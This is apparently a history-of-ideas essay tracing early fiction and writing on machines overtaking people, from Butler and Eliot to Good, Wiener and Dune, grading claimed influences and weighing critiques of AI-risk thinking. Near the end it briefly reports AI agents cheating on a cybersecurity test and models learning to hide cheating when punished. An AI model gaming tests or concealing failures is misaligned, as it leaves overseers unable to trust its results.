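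Newspapers then described Wiener as a new and better-educated Butler. This is weak evidence that journalists still read Butler, because they could have taken the comparison from the talk. Monti finds a similar reference to Butler in a 1964 article by the historian of technology Lewis Mumford.

Wiener adopted Butler's idea but treated it as a forecast that might still come true, whereas Butler had called the theory "obviously absurd" in *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*.

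Later magazine stories also resemble Butler's work. In Laurence Manning's "The Call of the Mech-Men" (1933), robots from another world are amused that people feed, tend and improve their machines while believing themselves the masters. Taylor and Dorin say this is similar to Butler's ideas, and they also find similarities in "Automata". The joke in Manning's story is close enough to make borrowing plausible, but establishing it would require evidence that Manning had read Butler.

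### The Butler in *Dune*

Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) is set thousands of years after the "Butlerian Jihad", a crusade against computers, thinking machines and conscious robots. Many readers assume that Herbert named it after Samuel Butler. Pessimists Archive writes that Butler's 1863 letter "is thought to have inspired" it, but doesn't say who thinks so. *A Butlerian Hauntology*, an academic article, proposes only a "possible genealogy" that starts with "The Book of the Machines" in *Erewhon* rather than the letter.

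Another possible namesake is Herbert's friend Frank Butler, who had helped start a popular revolt against a planned Seattle freeway and later became a lawyer. The blog post *Rage against the machine* (2014) says Herbert named the crusade after him, but the blogger warns that the only source he could find for Butler's part in the campaign was a newspaper article from 2000, cited on Wikipedia. The dates also raise doubts, because the city cancelled the freeway in 1970, five years after *Dune* came out. Herbert could have known about the campaign in its early days, or just liked his friend's surname. The 2000 article is worth finding, mainly to see whether the story comes from Herbert, who died in 1986, or from Frank Butler.

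We can't tell from the books which of the two Butlers Herbert had in mind. *Dune notes*, a page of quotations and commentary, argues that the Jihad was not a response to a robot uprising. In the novels, people had turned their thinking over to machines, which "permitted other men with machines to enslave them". In *Erewhon*, too, people destroy their machines before any machine attacks. But the Erewhonians destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, while Herbert's characters keep their spaceships and forbid only machines that imitate the human mind. Herbert's fear of people ruling others through machines is closer to what Wiener wrote about the governing machine in 1950 than to Samuel Butler's letter.

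In *Frank Herbert 1969 Willis E. McNelly DUNE Tape Interview*, Herbert said that *Dune* grew out of an article he had planned in 1953 about controlling sand dunes in Oregon, and that he read more than 200 books as background. He also quoted a definition of ecology that he had used in the novel, but couldn't remember where he had found it. He could have forgotten reading *Erewhon* too, so even a denial from him wouldn't settle whether it influenced him. He kept his research in folders, and a page of notes on *Erewhon* in one of them would prove that he had access to the book. Without such evidence the link is unsupported, however well the name fits.

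### Did Eliot copy *Erewhon*?

Butler thought that George Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon* when she wrote "Shadows of the Coming Race". *Babbage Meets Darwin* traces the charge to an entry in Butler's notebooks and a letter of 10 June 1880. His friend Eliza Savage may have given him the idea in a letter of September 1879, so Butler and Savage don't count as two independent witnesses. The notebook entry and the letters appeared in print between 1934 and 1962. Eliot died in December 1880 and probably never heard the accusation, so evidence on her side has to come from what is known about her reading and her friends.

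That evidence is fairly strong. Eliot read *On the Origin of Species* within days of its publication. She had been a close friend of the philosopher Herbert Spencer, an early advocate of evolution, since the early 1850s, and she came to know Darwin in the late 1860s. Her partner, George Henry Lewes, published a study in 1877 on whether animals are machines and whether feeling affects what a body does. Lewes matters most because his question about feeling resembles the question that sets Eliot's chapter apart from Butler's tract, which is whether consciousness is an "idle parasite".

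The other similarities are less distinctive. Both authors describe machines that reproduce and people who grow weak, but someone who knew Darwin's theory and had thought about factories could have arrived at either idea independently. Still, *Erewhon* had been on sale in England for seven years, so Eliot could easily have read it.

Taylor and Dorin write in their paper that "the reality is more complicated" than Butler believed. In their book, they argue that Eliot could have thought of everything in the chapter without Butler. They add in a note that she was possibly, and perhaps probably, alluding to *Erewhon*. These views are compatible, because an author can borrow an idea she could have invented herself.

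The title of Eliot's chapter suggests that she was alluding to *Erewhon* rather than plagiarizing it. It refers openly to *The Coming Race*, a novel by her friend Bulwer-Lytton, and many readers had taken *Erewhon* for that novel's sequel. Someone hiding a debt to *Erewhon* would have had little reason to remind readers of the connection. Eliot probably knew Butler's book and expected some readers to think of it, but there is no good evidence that she copied it.

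Some people had suspected Butler himself of copying Bulwer-Lytton's novel *The Coming Race*, and the literary scholar Marc Redfield has asked whether Eliot was deliberately plagiarising a plagiarist. In the preface to his second edition, Butler answered that he had written nearly all of *Erewhon* before he saw the first advertisement for *The Coming Race*, and that he avoided reading it until he had returned his last proofs. He was then surprised by how many small similarities there were. This is a good defence, and it should have made him slower to accuse Eliot because of a resemblance.

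### Turing, Good and *2001*

Donald Michie, who broke codes with Turing and Good at Bletchley Park and later became an AI researcher, recalled that the three of them used to discuss Turing's idea of a machine that learns as a child does. His recollection is good evidence that Good's interest in learning machines came partly from Turing. It doesn't extend to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, because no machine in Turing's two talks designs a better machine. A letter or a note of a conversation about that step would strengthen the case for Turing's influence.

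Good also discussed science fiction in his paper on the ultraintelligent machine. He found it curious that people so seldom raised the problem of controlling such a machine outside the genre, and added that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". He didn't name a story there, so the remark shows that the genre influenced him, but not that Wright or John W. Campbell did.

Ideas passed in the other direction when the director Stanley Kubrick took Good on as an adviser for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the computer HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew. In the novel of the same name by Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick, "Minsky and Good" discover in the 1980s how to make neural networks grow automatically. Good's influence on the technical background is therefore documented.

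HAL's violence need not have come from Good. Clarke had already discussed machine takeover in *Playboy* in 1961, before work on the film began. HAL also doesn't design a better computer, which is the idea most associated with Good.

### Ideas that several people reach alone

The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought that independent discovery by more than one person was the normal pattern in science. He and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 such cases, 179 with two discoverers and the rest with three or more. He argued that once the necessary knowledge is widely available, several people are likely to take the next step. He found that a number of people had thought of this theory before him.

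Merton's cases come from science, where nature limits the possible answers. Novelists have no such limit, so matching details in two plots need more explanation than two astronomers finding the same planet. But a general idea like Butler's, that machines might evolve, required little more than knowing Darwin's theory and living among machinery, as thousands of educated people did by the 1860s.

Marshall's "Ye Machine" is a likely example of independent invention. His subject was the mind, and he drew on Alexander Bain's psychology, Spencer's account of evolution and Charles Babbage's calculating machines. When he supposed that his machine "might make others like itself", he compared it to Paley's watch. He could have seen Butler's "The Mechanical Creation", which a London paper printed in July 1865, nearly two years before Marshall gave the first of his talks. Both men attended St John's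 College, Cambridge, but Butler left before Marshall arrived. Butler is even less likely to have drawn on Marshall, who never published the paper.

The French revolt stories probably owe nothing to Butler either. *Erewhon* did not appear in French until 1920, decades after *Ignis* (1883) and Han Ryner's story (1896). The machines in these stories behave like angry workers, and the authors could read about real strikes in the newspapers.

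The French stories may not be independent. Ryner wrote in the same language as *Ignis*, thirteen years later, and Émile Goudeau's undated story has the same title as Ryner's. The French stories therefore count as at least one independent invention, but not automatically as three.

### The links, graded

A link is documented if an author's statement or a record establishes it, probable if weaker evidence makes it more likely than not, and unsupported otherwise. An unsupported link may still be real.

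| Link | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Butler to Forster's writing in general | Forster's essay on *Erewhon* | documented |
| Butler to "The Machine Stops" | the same essay, and similar weak bodies | probable |
| Butler to Turing, as an illustration | citations in 1950 and in the later talk | documented |
| Butler to Wiener, on machine dominance | citation in 1960 | documented |
| Turing to Good, on learning machines | acquaintance, and Michie's recollection | probable |
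| Turing to Good, on the intelligence explosion | acquaintance only | unsupported |
| Good to *2001*, on technical background | his work as adviser, and his name in the novel | documented |
| Butler to Eliot, as an allusion | her title, and similar ideas | probable |
| Butler to Eliot, as copying | Butler's private accusation | unsupported |
| Butler to Herbert's *Dune* | the name, and a similar revolt | unsupported |
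| Butler to Manning | a similar joke | unsupported |
| Butler to Marshall | similar ideas | unsupported |
| Butler to the French revolt stories | a general similarity | unsupported |
| Karinthy to Čapek | factories where artificial beings make more of their kind | unsupported |

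## What people infer from the sequence

People who agree on every date in the chronology can still disagree about what the sequence means. Taylor and Dorin see one long conversation about machines and humanity, while Muehlhauser sees ideas developing gradually as many people pass them on. Some critics think present fears of AI carry over from fiction and rest on unchecked assumptions. The essayist Ben Landau-Taylor thinks the public wants stories of technological doom, and AI happens to be their current subject.

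### One conversation or many minds

Taylor and Dorin conclude that today's debates about AI continue "a conversation that has been in progress for over 150 years". The word "conversation" fits some of the early writers, who were responding to others. Forster was reacting to Wells, Wiener took up Butler's prediction in 1959, and Samuel published a refutation of Wiener the next year.

Other writers worked mostly in isolation. Marshall, for example, read "Ye Machine" only to a few friends. The French novelists who described revolts in the 1880s and 1890s don't appear in the survey, and there is no evidence that they had read Butler. So some English-speaking writers were responding to each other, while others were thinking about the same subject separately.

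The subject also changed over time. Taylor and Dorin observe that most of the writers they discuss thought the evolution of intelligent machines was inevitable, and that only Čapek wrote at any length about controlling how robots reproduce. Butler and Bernal thought that people could probably keep control only by giving up technological development altogether. Around 1960, Good and Wiener asked instead what aim to give the machine. Anyone who treats the whole period as one conversation could easily miss that shift.

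In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser argues that the ideas developed over many decades, "gradually as they passed from mind to mind", and did not come all at once from a few great men. The case against the great-men view is stronger than Muehlhauser knew, because Wright had described self-designing machines thirty years before Good.

A list of dates is not enough to show that ideas passed "from mind to mind." Good may never have read Wright, and new ideas would also have appeared gradually if people had reached them independently as computers improved.

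A list of new arguments for danger can't show how many people found those arguments convincing. A reader objected that Muehlhauser had cherry-picked his list by leaving out sceptics. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993, and the reader didn't name a text. Samuel's 1960 article would have been a good answer, and so would "Lucubratio Ebria", in which Butler attacked his own letter in 1865.

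### Fears carried over from fiction

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) studied what academic papers on AI and human extinction take for granted. On 27 September 2024 they searched two large academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, and found 233 entries. After removing duplicates and papers that weren't really about the subject, they had 81 left, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

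Bareis and colleagues found that many of the papers described a contest between machines and people. Some assumed that machines would become conscious, without explaining how. Many gave numerical estimates for events that have never happened, such as one author's 5% chance of human-level AI within a few years. Almost none discussed the chips, money and politics that AI development depends on. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures in these papers are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible forecasts. The phrase comes from another writer, who used it for problems that would be nice to have compared with today's real ones.

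In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and researcher Grba (2025) puts more of the blame on science fiction. He argues that it makes certain ideas attractive to scientists and engineers whether or not the ideas are valid. He adds that in many accounts of superintelligence, replacing the word with "magic" or "deity" would not change the meaning.

Early warnings about AI also appeared outside fiction. Butler's letter ran in a newspaper, Turing spoke on the radio, and Wiener published in *Science*. Bareis and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe these concerns as "once confined to science fiction". Grba's history of runaway AI starts with scientists, beginning with von Neumann in the 1940s and continuing through Good. Fiction did have some influence, since Good wrote that it is sometimes worth taking science fiction seriously.

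Grba also says that Bostrom's 2014 book assumes any intelligent actor will tend to dominate, because natural selection made animals that way. Bostrom's 2003 paper used the example of paperclips to make nearly the opposite point, that an artificial mind need not have anything like human motives.

The complaint about missing economics and politics is stronger, and the older texts make it look stronger still because they discuss both. Butler explained in *Erewhon* that owners keep paying for better machines because they profit from them. Wright described employers and households replacing people one decision at a time, and Cade's 1966 argument depends on rivalry between nations. If recent authors had simply carried over the old fears, they would have carried over these explanations too.

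The review's one serious limitation is that its sample leaves out most of the blogs and books that, by its own account, dominate this debate. It therefore shows that the academic papers are weak on economics and politics, but not that the best-known arguments are.

### An appetite for doom

*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Landau-Taylor's April 2026 essay in Palladium, is about what the public feared and when. Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear during the Industrial Revolution that technology would destroy civilisation. In the 1860s, British intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would end with it, but the public took almost no notice.

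According to Landau-Taylor, writers and politicians across the West abruptly began to warn after the First World War that new weapons would end civilisation. In 1932, the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin predicted in the British parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Later generations feared nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution and global warming. Fear of AI followed the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

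Landau-Taylor thinks each popular fear develops in much the same way. Intellectuals describe something that could destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then argue, on much weaker grounds, that it will happen within a decade or two, and journalists and activists drop the remaining caveats. People wait twenty or thirty years and then lose interest, usually without anyone refuting the original argument. Landau-Taylor adds that readers should still judge each prediction on its technical merits.

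A text that nobody read can't refute a claim about popular fear. The Luddites are a better test, because thousands of people supported them in the 1810s, but they feared for their livelihoods, not civilisation. Stories about the end of the world also sold well before 1914. *The Latest Apocalypse of the End of the World*, an 1898 article about H. G. Wells in the *Review of Reviews*, opens with a natural catastrophe rather than a technological one, the chance that the human race will be frozen out of its home.

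Novels about future wars briefly made George Griffith the most popular science-fiction author in Britain. But the literary historian I. F. Clarke found that these stories imagined short battles and heroic individuals, and badly underestimated what a modern war would be like. The public was already buying stories about terrible new weapons before 1914, though there is little sign that readers expected civilisation to end.

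### Did Butler and Grove have an audience?

Butler recalled that the first edition of *Erewhon* sold out in about three weeks, helped by favourable reviews in the *Pall Mall Gazette* and *The Spectator* in April 1872. The printer had to set the type again, and further printings followed. More than forty years before the First World War, Londoners could therefore buy a book that raised the idea that machines might rule people.

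*Erewhon* doesn't seem to have frightened its readers, though. Some reviewers thought the chapters on machines made fun of Darwin, and a friend of Butler's attributed the book's success to "the sound of a new voice". That fits Landau-Taylor's claim, which is about fear, not whether the idea existed. Butler's 1863 letter is an even weaker counterexample, because there is no evidence that it alarmed anyone in Christchurch.

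Butler's later fame does little to change this. In December 1919, the article *Samuel Butler*, by the London correspondent of *The Press*, praised a new memoir of him that cost two guineas, a high price for a book. New World Encyclopedia's *Samuel Butler (novelist)* mentions a twenty-volume collected edition from the 1920s, but the publisher printed only 750 copies. Reprints show that a publisher expected some demand, but not which of an author's ideas the buyers cared about.

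Grove's audience is harder to judge. Author Wars' *The Wreck of a World* lists an 1890 copy as the sixth edition. If that is right, the novel sold steadily, and its first edition more likely appeared in 1889, the year that SF Encyclopedia and Victorian Research Web's *Reginald Colebrooke Reade* give. But Author Wars has misdated other books, and "edition" could mean a small batch. Six batches of 250, for example, would total only 1,500 copies.

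Routledge reprinted Grove's novel in a scholarly eight-volume set, which is evidence that historians are interested in it, but not that people read it in 1890. Grove described a machine catastrophe well before 1914, but no known review or letter shows that the public took it as a warning. Neither his case nor Butler's contradicts Landau-Taylor, although Butler did not lack readers.

Word counts could test the claim more directly, as long as they allow for the size of the archive. In an invented example, a newspaper archive has 12 mentions of machines mastering people in 40 million words from the 1890s, and 30 in 200 million words from the 1920s. The number of mentions more than doubles, but the rate falls by half, from 0.3 to 0.15 per million words. Someone would then have to read a sample of the mentions, because the count would include jokes and theatre reviews as well as worried editorials.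 Counts from digitised books also usually give a bestseller the same weight as a book that sold fifty copies.

The press coverage of Mountbatten's 1946 speech is a better objection to one part of the Palladium essay. Landau-Taylor says that fear of an AI apocalypse became mainstream only recently, but newspapers around the world were already warning about "the monster in control" in the late 1940s. Editors evidently thought that readers would be interested. The coverage doesn't show whether readers were afraid or whether any fear lasted, though letters to those newspapers might help to answer that.

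### Did online communities invent AI risk?

The idea of AI risk is decades older than 2000, so the claim that people on the internet invented it around then is false. In 1959, Good circulated his argument about an explosion of machine design. Wiener published his warning about machines with the wrong purpose in 1960, and Cade described an international race towards machine rule in 1966. All three came before the Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991.

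A narrower version of the claim is much more reasonable. Grba calls Bostrom the originator of existential risk studies, the academic field concerned with threats to human survival, and traces its early growth to a 2002 essay. Over the following years, the field gained institutions and money from technology companies. Yudkowsky's book-length 2001 document and the 2003 paperclip examples date from the same period. In 1970, Good had called for an association to study the subject, but online communities did far more to make it a field people could join.

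Bareis and colleagues cite other critics who trace this movement to a group of ideologies, including transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves. These ideologies may explain why some people took up the subject in the 1990s, but they can't explain why Wiener did in 1959.

### Why an old fear is weak evidence

Some people draw the opposite conclusion, that a fear with such a long history must have something in it. Bayes' rule offers a way to check. It starts with the odds that the danger is real and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't:

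new odds = old odds × P(stories | danger) / P(stories | no danger)

The old stories would probably exist whether or not thinking machines are dangerous, because none of the writers had seen one. Lucian was making fun of people who believed in magic, Butler had been reading Darwin, and the French novelists could read about strikes in the newspapers.

Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.111, and that stories of machine revolt had a 95% chance of existing if the danger is real and a 90% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the odds to about 0.117 and the probability to 10.5%. If both chances were 95%, the probability would stay at 10%.

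Counting each story separately would be a mistake, because the authors borrowed from each other and wrote about the same factories. The second story adds very little to the first, yet multiplying by that ratio once for each of the twenty stories would nearly triple the odds.

By comparison, a safety test on a real AI system might produce a result that has a 60% chance of occurring if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. The ratio of those chances is 3, so the result would raise the probability of danger from 10% to 25%. One good test like this would be stronger evidence than everything written about rebellious machines before 1950.

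The same reasoning applies to people who dismiss the danger because of where the fear came from. Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its origin instead of the reasons for it. If somebody fears AI only because of a film, learning that the film was invented should return them to the 10% they started with, not to zero. It shouldn't change the estimate of anyone who has better reasons. Even if powerful companies benefit from the fear, that doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

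Palladium opens with the observation that civilisation has survived every predicted apocalypse so far. This is weak evidence about whether a fatal danger exists, because only people in a surviving civilisation could make the observation. The famines that Paul Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s are a better test, because people would have been there to see them. The failure of his prediction is a good reason to distrust confident dates from popular forecasters, but it is weaker evidence about what AI systems can do.

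Old arguments can be more useful than old stories because readers can check them against later events. In Christiano's example, AI agents cheated on a cybersecurity test. This supports Wiener's account of how a badly chosen score goes wrong, although cheating on a test is much less serious than ruining a country.

### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that, sixty years after Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine, nobody had observed any of the things the argument for catastrophe depends on: sustained self-improvement, machines with strategic awareness of their own, and lethal misalignment that engineers can't fix. He thinks their absence requires "a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about catastrophe in the near future.

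El Louadi's article is dated 30 November 2025, and most of its evidence comes from the three years before. He reports that attempts at AI self-improvement produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. He says that people conceived every major advance in the design of AI models, and that performance improved smoothly as companies spent more on computing, with no sudden acceleration. He also reports that research spending grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while annual gains on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

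Two of these points are weaker than they look. El Louadi's smooth curve shows predicted performance, not measured performance. He calculated it from the growth in computing using a known formula, so it would have been smooth even if real systems had improved suddenly. Gains on MMLU also have to shrink as scores approach 100%, since a system that already scores 90% can't gain another 16 points.

Sixty years without an intelligence explosion are weaker evidence against Good's argument than El Louadi suggests. Good's explosion starts only when a machine can design machines better than people can, and for nearly all that time no machine came close. Suppose the chance of seeing no explosion by late 2025 was 95% if Good was right and 100% if he was wrong. Someone who initially gave Good a 50% chance of being right should then lower it only to about 49%. The evidence against Good's timing is much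 stronger, since he expected a really useful artificial brain between about 1972 and 1989.

El Louadi also writes, without giving figures, that standard techniques have cut the rate of catastrophic failures by orders of magnitude year after year. Christiano's November 2026 lectures give reason for caution, because punishing models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Some of the reported decline could therefore be due to failures becoming harder to catch.

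Christiano was forecasting a takeover, so the lectures don't contradict El Louadi's observation that nobody had yet seen an intelligence explosion. El Louadi also wrote that data up to 2025 couldn't rule out later acceleration.
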